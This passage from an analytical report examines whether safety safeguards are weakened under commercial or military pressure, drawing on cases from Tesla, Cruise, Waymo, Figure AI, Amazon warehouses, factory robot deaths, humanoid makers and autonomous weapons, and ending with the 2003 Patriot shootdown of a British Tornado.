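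Many human drivers also make rolling stops, and under Tesla's conditions most would be harmless. But the car could roll through safely only if its cameras had detected everyone nearby. A full stop also protects a cyclist the cameras have missed, because it gives both the car and the cyclist more time. The lack of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, since Tesla's report does not give the number of junctions the cars had rolled through.

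A year later NHTSA pressed Tesla into a larger recall, of nearly 363,000 cars, because FSD could make errors around junctions and did not always follow speed limits (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). Tesla still kept developing faster driving profiles. In October 2025 it introduced "Mad Max", and NHTSA asked the company for information about it. In December 2025 Musk wrote that the newest version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, which would loosen a rule meant to keep them watching the road.

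### Tesla's removal of radar

In May 2021 Tesla announced that new cars would rely on cameras instead of radar. It later disabled the radar in cars already on the road. Musk had argued that cameras were far more precise and that radar only added confusion when the two disagreed. Leaving out the radar also saves money on every car.

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* quotes a *Washington Post* investigation in which former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts described an increase in crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar. Their accounts do not compare crash rates for similar cars with and without radar, which would be much stronger evidence. Removing radar also did not obviously eliminate false stops. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Teslas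 from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cameras can cope with glare, fog and dust, and whether the software warns drivers in time when they cannot. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Just Auto reports nine incidents that may be connected with the problem, including one fatal crash and two with injuries. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later software update might have affected three of them.

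In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July the agency asked Tesla for more evidence in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek. The agency also asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla switched the warning that FSD gives when its cameras perform poorly from red to yellow and removed the sound.

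The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar prevented crashes, but it doesn't show how many it prevented or how much false braking it caused. The quieter warning is easier to assess because a supervised system relies on the driver taking over when it fails. A less noticeable alert weakens that protection unless Tesla can show that drivers respond just as quickly.

### The Benavides verdict and Tesla's driverless service

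In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. Plaintiffs suing Tesla argued that the company had designed Autopilot for motorways and could have used a geofence to keep it off other roads. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

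In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said the driver alone was at fault, because pressing the accelerator had overridden the system, and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict reflects a jury's view of disputed evidence and is not an engineering finding, but it showed that leaving out a geofence can expose a company to large damages.

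Other federal investigations of Tesla are still open. One, which began in October 2025, covers about 2.88 million cars and concerns FSD running red lights and entering lanes against traffic, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. This is the highest monthly count so far, but the count would rise if people used the system more, even if the crash rate stayed the same.

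Tesla also runs taxis without a supervising driver. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service there on 3 September 2026. The car has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger cannot take control the way the operator of Uber's test car could.

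Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards. On the day service began, NHTSA opened an audit of that certification, in part to examine whether Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By mid-September the agency had ordered Tesla to prove its case under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026).

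In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as evidence and reports no crashes or injuries. The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

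The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay still after others, and because of the mistake, it pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed still. A camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

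Cruise programmed its cars to prioritise moving out of traffic over staying still after what the software took to be a minor collision. There were sensible reasons for this, since a stationary car can cause another crash, and city officials had complained for months about driverless cars blocking streets and fire engines. But a car can't move safely unless its software knows where everyone is, and the software is likely to lose track of someone during a collision. No investigator has shown that Cruise relaxed a stricter rule under pressure. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, but their allegation was about the whole programme rather than this rule.

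Evidence that Cruise withheld information is much stronger. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials the day after the crash. Staff planned to show a video without commentary, but internet problems interrupted the playback at some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and its statements to journalists.

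Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. Cruise was paying for the review, so the review's criticisms are more convincing than its conclusion about intent. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

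California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The fines were tiny in comparison. As with nuclear plants, the threat of a shutdown can encourage a company to be careful, but can also tempt it to hide a bad crash.

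### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the best test of whether a less cautious car can still be safe. In 2025, passengers and reporters noticed that its cars in San Francisco were starting, merging and changing lanes more readily. Waymo told *The Wall Street Journal* that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive", and that the change was necessary for the service to grow in such a busy city. Hesitant cars had held up traffic and confused other drivers.

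Waymo publishes crash figures that allow a rough comparison with human drivers in the same cities. A peer-reviewed study by its researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. Crashes with a reported injury were about 80 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent. Waymo's figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, show about the same reduction in injury crashes and about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

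The second total includes the first, so comparing them shows roughly what happened in between. If the injury rate had been twice as high over the additional 70 million miles, the reduction over those miles would have been 60 per cent instead of 80, and the reduction for the whole 127 million miles would have fallen to about 69 per cent. The overall reduction stayed close to 80 per cent, so Waymo's cars almost certainly did not become twice as dangerous while they were becoming more assertive.

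This calculation could miss a smaller increase. Waymo introduced the changes gradually, some of them perhaps after September, while it was also entering new areas and improving other parts of its software. Its researchers chose the human benchmark and adjusted it for injuries that people do not report to the police, although outsiders can check the crash reports that Waymo sends to NHTSA. The 127 million miles are also too few to determine the effect on deaths, because human drivers would be involved in only one or two fatal crashes over that distance at the national rate.

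Insurance claims data support the same conclusion. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected from human drivers. Liability claims are useful because they give less weight to crashes that someone else caused. However, these miles predate the cars' more assertive driving.

An average can also hide a serious failure in a particular situation. In the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped, with their lights flashing, to let children on or off. The school district in Austin counted about 20 cases, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars. It acknowledged that they should behave better but defended its overall safety record. No investigator has established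 that assertive driving caused these violations, and a failure to recognise the buses' signals could explain them equally well.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact, whereas an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison assumes the human would have approached at the same speed, but a cautious driver might already have slowed outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough.

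Waymo's record suggests that a company can remove unnecessary hesitation without causing many more injuries if the car detects people reliably and reacts quickly. Its cars could wait less because their sensors and brakes gave them more margin for error. Uber's car delayed braking because its software could not reliably tell real hazards from false ones, and the operator who should have intervened was distracted.

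### Does waiting for safer cars cost lives?

Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, so delaying a safer alternative also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated hundreds of possible futures to compare allowing driverless cars onto the roads once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly every future, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades.

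A simplified example shows how releasing driverless cars early could save lives. Suppose they replace a tenth of all driving, and that tenth would otherwise cause 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 400 lives a year, so waiting five years for better ones would mean 2,000 more deaths. If experience on the road also helps developers make the cars 90 per cent safer two years sooner, early release would save another 3,200 lives in each of those two years, for a total of 8,400.

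The argument depends on the public continuing to accept the cars after they kill people. In the same example, suppose early release does not speed up development, and an early scandal keeps the cars off the road for one year after they have become 90 per cent safer. The delay would lead to 3,600 additional deaths, more than the 2,000 that starting early would prevent. This is a realistic danger, because Cruise lost its permits three weeks after one crash, although its lack of candour probably made the reaction worse.

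Companies also can't easily know that a car is 10 per cent safer before releasing it. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death just to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers, as Kalra and her colleague Susan Paddock calculated in 2016. Injuries are more common, so a company could compare injury rates sooner, but these may not predict deaths well, because a company could reduce minor collisions without fixing a rare fatal fault.

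Critics also question the comparison with an average driver. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober and careful person might be safer driving than riding in a car that is only slightly safer than average. Pedestrians may reasonably object to a car that makes its passengers safer but puts pedestrians at greater risk, even if total deaths fall. Defenders of early release can reply that pedestrians already face drunk and exhausted drivers without having agreed to it. Waymo's figures support this defense, because its largest reported improvements include a reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

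However, the argument only justifies releasing cars that are already safer than human drivers, and nobody had shown that Uber's test car was in 2018. Keeping the second operator might have slowed development a little, since the same staff would have covered fewer test miles, but it would have given someone else a chance to notice Herzberg.

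## Have safeguards been weakened in factory, warehouse and humanoid robots?

No regulator publishes the kind of accident records for humanoid or warehouse robots that exist for self-driving cars. Most of what outsiders know about these robots comes from a lawsuit, a Senate inquiry, investigations of deaths and the makers' announcements.

### A safety engineer's lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI is a Californian start-up that builds humanoids for factories and homes. In September 2025 investors valued it at $39 billion, and in the same month it dismissed Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety. Gruendel sued in a federal court in California on 21 November. He alleges that Figure rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). A Figure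 spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* is the fullest press account and quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel alleges that when he arrived in late 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing the robots' risks. He says Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved his first safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. According to the complaint, Adcock asked early in 2025 what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says he wrote a second plan and then a shorter version, but that Adcock never replied.

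In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

The test result alone would not show that Figure did anything wrong, because ordinary factory arms can also break a skull, which is why factories fence them off. Gruendel's more serious allegation is that Figure's staff worked close to the robots without that kind of protection. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), which draws on the complaint, lists missing barriers and training, unreliable emergency stops and no dependable way for the robots to sense people. Gruendel alleges that one robot malfunctioned and punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee, and that a robot came within two feet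 of kicking someone in the head.

He also alleges that Figure weakened specific safeguards:

- **The emergency stop.** Gizmodo describes an effort to add a stop button that Figure first supported and then more or less abandoned. The blog post and a French law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), describe it as an effort to certify the stop. The robots could therefore have had a stop button that no one had shown to be reliable. Certification is especially useful for a humanoid, because cutting the power to a standing robot can make it fall on someone.
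- **A physical safety feature.** Gruendel says he discovered in August that Figure had removed it because of how it looked. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, names Edelberg as the person who disliked it, while the blog post mentions only "an engineer". None of these accounts identifies the feature, so it is impossible to tell how much protection it gave.
- **The safety plan.** Gruendel presented a plan to two prospective investors, and he claims that it helped persuade them to invest. He alleges that Edelberg then "gutted" it, and that he warned the company's leaders that this could look fraudulent.

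The press accounts disagree about when Figure cut the plan. Landymore puts the change before the July impact tests, while Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, puts it in September, when the funding round closed. The earlier date would be worse for Figure, because investors would have invested in a company that had already dropped the plan they liked. The accounts also differ on a smaller point, the depth of the gash in the refrigerator. Robotics & Automation News (2025) cites Futurism for a depth of three-quarters of an inch, but Landymore's article for Futurism quotes a quarter of an inch from the complaint.

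Gruendel also says that when Figure dismissed him on 2 September, it cited a "change in business direction", whereas its spokesperson later cited poor performance. He says that the day after the impact test he received a $10,000 raise, with a note praising his "continued growth and impact". If the note is genuine, the claim of poor performance is harder to believe, although a working relationship can break down in the five weeks between a raise and a dismissal. Figure's lawyers may point to a LinkedIn post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach", but that post was mainly about the battery, and he was writing as an employee.

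No court had tested any of these claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). A verdict might not settle whether the robots were dangerous, because the suit is about retaliation. Gruendel could win by showing that he reasonably believed Figure was breaking the law and that it fired him for saying so, while Figure could win by proving that it had another reason for firing him, even if he was right about the robots. The test data and internal messages would be much better evidence about safety than the verdict.

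More people may now be exposed to any risk the robots pose. Adcock said in November 2026 that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff.

### Amazon's robots and the pace of work

A robot can also follow all of its protective rules while the work around it injures people. In a traditional Amazon warehouse, workers called pickers walk between shelves to collect the items in each order. In a robotic warehouse, low wheeled robots carry the shelves to a picker who stands at a workstation. The robots drive in a fenced area, and workers who must enter it can wear a vest that slows nearby robots. These safeguards prevent collisions, but they do not limit how often the picker bends, reaches and lifts. The robots have also eliminated most of the walking, which used to give pickers a break between items.

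In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report on injuries in Amazon's warehouses. Only one party's staff wrote it, but they interviewed more than 130 workers and obtained internal documents about two Amazon projects, Soteria and Elderwand.

Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020 to find out what was causing injuries. The team found a link between the speed of work and injuries. It also linked fewer injuries to two temporary pandemic policies, under which Amazon had stopped disciplining people for working too slowly and had let them take more time off. The team recommended keeping both policies, but according to the Senate staff, Amazon's leaders declined.

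In 2021, Project Elderwand studied pickers at robotic workstations. Its team found that the risk of back injury rose with the number of items a person picked, and calculated an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds. The Senate staff say Amazon did not adopt the protections the team proposed, partly out of concern for the effect on customers.

Amazon called the Senate report "wrong on the facts" and said it relied on selective and outdated information. The company said that it does not set fixed quotas, and that a second internal team had reviewed Soteria's methods and found its conclusions invalid. It also cited a Washington State judge's ruling that rejected regulators' claims that its pace of work was hazardous. By Amazon's figures, its recorded injury rate in the United States had fallen by 28 per cent since 2019.

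Amazon may be right about Soteria. The pandemic changed staffing, order volumes and warehouse layouts, so a change in discipline may not explain why injuries fell. But outsiders can't judge the second team's review without seeing its analysis. The pandemic is a weaker objection to Elderwand, which examined the narrower question of how often a person can safely repeat one movement. In the same month as the Senate report, Amazon settled a federal case about strain injuries by paying $145,000 and agreeing to company-wide measures to prevent them.

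Comparisons of robotic and traditional warehouses give mixed results. In 2020 the journalist Will Evans, of the news organisation Reveal, obtained Amazon's internal records for 150 warehouses. Between 2016 and 2019, serious injuries were over 50 per cent more common at the robotic sites. Evans reported that managers at some of them expected up to 400 picks an hour, compared with about 100 in a traditional warehouse. At 400 an hour, a picker would pass Elderwand's limit in less than five hours. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found a smaller gap in data for 2021, with 7.3 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites and 5.7 at the others.

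*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a paper by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, found that robotic Amazon warehouses had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more injuries that were less severe. Robots take over some of the more dangerous work, while the people at the workstations repeat the same few movements faster, which would explain both effects. Evans may have reached a different result partly because he counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or lighter duties, and strained backs and shoulders often lead to lighter duties.

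None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the robots. Amazon tends to put them in large, busy warehouses, which might have had more injuries even without them. Senate staff found that Amazon's company-wide injury rate in 2023 was over 30 per cent above the industry average but nearly twice the rate at other companies' warehouses. The two figures differ because Amazon is so large that its own injuries raise the average. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that employ at least 1,000 people, but many of those are its own.

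Nothing in this evidence suggests that Amazon loosened a rule about how its robots move near people. It allegedly gave up a limit on human effort, which no robot safety function covers. Such a limit could be made a safety function, because the software that sends a shelf to a workstation also determines how soon the picker has to lift the next item. A designer could cap the number of picks in a shift, just as they cap an arm's speed near a person. The cap would reduce output every day, whereas most false stops are occasional, so a warehouse operator would have more reason to resist the cap.

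### Deaths in factory robot cells

Robots have probably made factory work safer overall. Rania Gihleb and colleagues found in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022) that American areas where industry adopted more robots had fewer workplace injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered the rate by about 1.2 cases a year per 100 workers, presumably because robots were doing jobs that used to injure people.

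Deaths involving robots are rare. Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency, searched death records from 1992 to 2017 and found 41, between one and two a year. In 78 per cent of them a robot struck the person, often while that person was doing maintenance and the robot was moving under its own power. The records are too brief to show how many of the victims, or their employers, had bypassed a safeguard.

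Some accident investigations have found that workers bypassed safeguards. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki factory in Japan, went to check a malfunctioning robot. Opening the gate in its fence would have cut the power, but Urada apparently climbed over the fence. The robot started moving and pushed him into another machine. In 1984 a worker at a die-casting plant in Michigan entered a robot's working area, apparently to clear away scrap metal, and the robot pinned him against a steel post. NIOSH found that he had got past the safety rail even though the area had an interlocked gate, which stops the robot when opened. He had finished a week's training in robotics only three weeks earlier.

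The best-documented case of an employer's responsibility is the death of Regina Elsea, 20, at a car-parts factory in Alabama in June 2016. The factory belonged to Ajin USA, a supplier to Hyundai and Kia. When the assembly line stopped, Elsea and three colleagues went into a robot's cell to clear the fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. Federal inspectors found that Ajin had not made its workers follow lockout, which requires anyone entering a machine to first cut its power and lock the switch off. They proposed penalties of about $2.5 million for Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the lockout rule and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate.

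All three victims had gone in to deal with a problem while the robot still had power. German safety professionals likewise said that safeguards are most often bypassed during troubleshooting. In these cases the protection failed because a worker went around it or an employer did not enforce it, not because the robot's maker had weakened it. A better gate sensor or a stricter software setting would not have helped Urada.

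Time pressure is a plausible motive, since a stopped line earns nothing and locking out a machine takes several minutes. But investigators usually establish which safeguard failed without finding out why someone avoided it. Ajin's plea proves that the company knowingly broke the rule, but not how much production it gained by doing so.

### Makers that sell safety

Industrial customers say they care about safety, and a maker that can satisfy them should sell more robots. In its 2025 survey of automation professionals, Fraunhofer IPA found that safety was the most common concern for every type of robot. Fifty-four per cent of those who answered a question about humanoids saw additional safety challenges in using them, and a third were not sure how to bring them into a workplace safely.

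In September 2026 Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without barriers. Customers had to keep earlier Digits behind walls. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that "you cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse" on those terms, in a report carried by Claims Journal as *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Diez said each robot needed an enclosure of 10 by 20, presumably in feet. For 150 robots, that would take up about 2,800 square metres of floor. A robot that can safely work without an enclosure saves the customer money, so Agility has a commercial reason to make the safety system good enough.

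Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI software to detect people nearby. If a collision is possible, it can stop or sit down. Sitting helps because a seated humanoid is much less likely to topple if its motors switch off. The robot also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, and a separate software-based system controls its response in real time.

This is the maker's description of its own design, and Bloomberg's report mentions no independent certification of the new safety system. The report also notes that robots with legs are less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels. A laser scanner is fairly easy to test, but it takes far more work to find out how often AI software for detecting people misses someone who is crouching, partly hidden or carrying a large box.

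Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of work at customers' sites. Even if they had seriously injured nobody, the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury every 22,000 hours by the 3/*n* rule, or roughly one for every 11 years of full-time work. Most of those hours also came from earlier models behind barriers, so they are weak evidence about robots that work without barriers.

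Agility's finances could make it more careful or more hurried. The company earned about $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140 million, although it reports $300 million in multiyear orders and plans to go public through a merger. An early injury could ruin its main selling point, but a company losing that much money also has a strong reason to deliver robots soon, like the start-up that gains by cutting its testing short.

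Makers of home robots often advertise light or soft bodies. In October 2025, the Californian-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid that weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft polymer body under a knitted suit. Figure announced Figure 03 the same month, weeks after it dismissed Gruendel. It says the new robot is 9 per cent lighter than Figure 02 and has foam padding and a washable textile covering. Figure evidently thinks families want a robot that looks and feels gentle, whether or not Gruendel's claims about the previous one are true.

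A soft, light body reduces the force of a blow, but the robot can still fall downstairs onto a child or spill boiling water. Homes are also less predictable than factories. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data. Cass points to children, pets, clutter and changing light, and thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting data about rare failures. iMerit sells services that would help fill that gap, but the comparison is reasonable because humanoids have hardly begun to work in homes.

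In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or 56 per cent, in 30 homes where they had not trained. This is the most detailed public result from Figure's home trials, but it measures usefulness, not safety. It doesn't separate harmless failures, such as a pause, from dangerous ones, such as a dropped knife. Adcock has said that Figure will sell to consumers only after it has proved the robots safe and reliable.

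Some makers offer certificates as evidence that their robots are safe. The Chinese company AiMOGA Robotics announced in a press release, *World's First* (2025), that its humanoid Mornine had received European certification for machinery safety after an assessment by TÜV Rheinland, an independent testing organisation. Buyers may well find a certificate more convincing than a maker's promise, but it applies to a particular design and its intended use, and no finished international standard yet covers the hazards specific to robots that have to balance. A certificate for a robot that greets customers in a showroom would not show that the same robot could safely lift an elderly person out of bed.

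Figure tried to win trust another way, by announcing a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. The center would test how stable the company's robots were and how well they recognised people and animals, according to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. If Gruendel's allegations are true, Figure was advertising its commitment to safety while cutting back its safety work. Customers and investors could not have detected this from the announcement, so a firm can profit from a reputation for safety without paying for all the work that reputation implies.

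### Has price competition made humanoids less safe?

Chinese companies dominate the humanoid market and have cut prices sharply. Koetsier puts China's share at 95 per cent and describes one $3,555 humanoid as slow, basic and cheap. Unitree, one of the best-known Chinese makers, launched its R1 in 2025 at $5,900, less than a third of the price of 1X's Neo.

Price competition could either increase or reduce injuries from these robots. It could make their safety systems less reliable by leading manufacturers to leave out duplicate sensors, backup processors and outside testing, which are expensive and don't improve a demonstration video. But cheaper robots are often smaller and tend to have weaker motors, so they may do less harm when they hit someone. The R1 weighs about 25 kilograms and Figure 02 about 70, so at the same speed the R1 carries about a third as much energy into a collision.

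No public data can show which effect is larger. Researchers would need each model's injury count and the hours it had worked near people, and makers do not routinely publish either figure. Videos of humanoids thrashing or lunging at crowds circulate widely online, but they leave out the hours in which nothing happened, and dramatic malfunctions are more likely to attract viewers than quiet ones.

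Even with full reporting, it would take time to learn whether cheap humanoids injure people more often than expensive ones. Suppose expensive humanoids injured someone once every 100,000 hours, and cheap ones did so twice as often. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2.3 million hours of records for each group, which is 35 times what Agility's robots have logged. They would also have to compare robots doing similar work, because a cheap humanoid in a university laboratory, among engineers who know how to switch it off, could have a better record than an expensive one in a busy warehouse even if its safety system were worse.

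## Why would armed forces want different protective rules?

A weapon can't have a rule against harming any human, because its users want it to harm their enemies. Sawyer gave this as a reason to expect armies to reject a First Law. Protective rules for armed robots instead limit whom or what the machine may attack and specify who decides. A drone might be allowed to attack only tanks, only inside a marked area and only for the next half-hour, and it might need a person's approval before each strike.

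Human authorisation is especially hard to keep in a war because every approval takes time and requires a working radio link and a trained person. But armed forces also have selfish reasons to keep it, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their own people.

### Why armies want to relax human authorisation

In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CSIS wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so it has a reason to stress the benefits, but the practical problems it describes are real.

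Most military drones need a continuous link to a human operator. When jamming, hills or distance break the link, the drone usually crashes or drifts off course. Suppose a $500 drone reaches its target on one flight in five because jamming stops the others. Each hit then costs $2,500. If $200 of extra electronics let the drone carry on without a link, and three flights in five then succeeded, each hit would cost about $1,170 and the same crews would score three times as many hits.

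Jamming alone doesn't justify letting a drone choose its own target, because a pilot can select the target on a screen and leave the drone to steer itself after the link fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. An army needs to give up human selection only if the link fails before anyone can see the target.

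The shortage of operators is also a weaker argument than it seems for automating the decision to attack. CSIS estimates that a strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Automating every job except the commander's would save most of the labour. The commander becomes a bottleneck only when there are a great many drones. At 30 seconds per decision, one person could approve 120 strikes an hour, though probably without considering each one carefully.

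Speed is a better reason to remove human approval, at least in defence. A missile travelling at a kilometre a second will arrive a minute after it appears on radar 60 kilometres away. If ten arrive together, an operator who considers them one at a time has six seconds for each. Armed forces have used automatic defences against missiles for decades. Because a missile has nobody aboard, the main danger is that the system will mistake something else for a missile.

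Cheap drones have made air defense harder. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, or 170 a day, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while a Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates. A defender therefore needs large numbers of cheap interceptors, and may not have enough people to guide each one.

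Armies also fear that an enemy will relax its rules first. US officials have said that competitors could compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). This resembles the AI developers' policies that let a company adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks them. The incentive to relax rules is probably stronger in war. In the Armstrong race model, teams took the most risk when losing to a rival seemed as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how a country at war sees defeat.

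It is unclear how far ahead any enemy is. CSIS writes that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, citing its V2U drone, but also that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". According to Just Security, the description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how Ukraine's allies see Russian weapons. An army that overestimates its rival may relax its own rules unnecessarily and give the rival a reason to do the same.

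### Why commanders also want restraint

Commanders need to know what their weapons will do. A drone that attacks unexpectedly can spoil an ambush or hit a friendly vehicle, and soldiers who don't trust a weapon may refuse to use it. The law of war also forbids attacking civilians, and it forbids attacking military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders remain responsible for obeying these rules when a machine carries out the attack.

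An army itself suffers most of the harm from friendly fire, in dead soldiers, lost aircraft and damaged alliances. Harm to civilians in enemy territory falls mostly on outsiders, like the harm a company's delivery robot does to a pedestrian. An army therefore has more reason to prevent friendly fire than to protect foreign civilians, unless courts, allies or voters punish it for both. Even this strong incentive did not stop American Patriot air-defence batteries from shooting down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

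### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery uses radar to track incoming objects, and its software classifies them and recommends which to shoot. On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, described a series of failures:

1. The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its criteria were very broad, because they covered many such missiles from around the world.
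2. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not answer. The board thought a power failure was the likeliest reason. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal.
3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired.

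Both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

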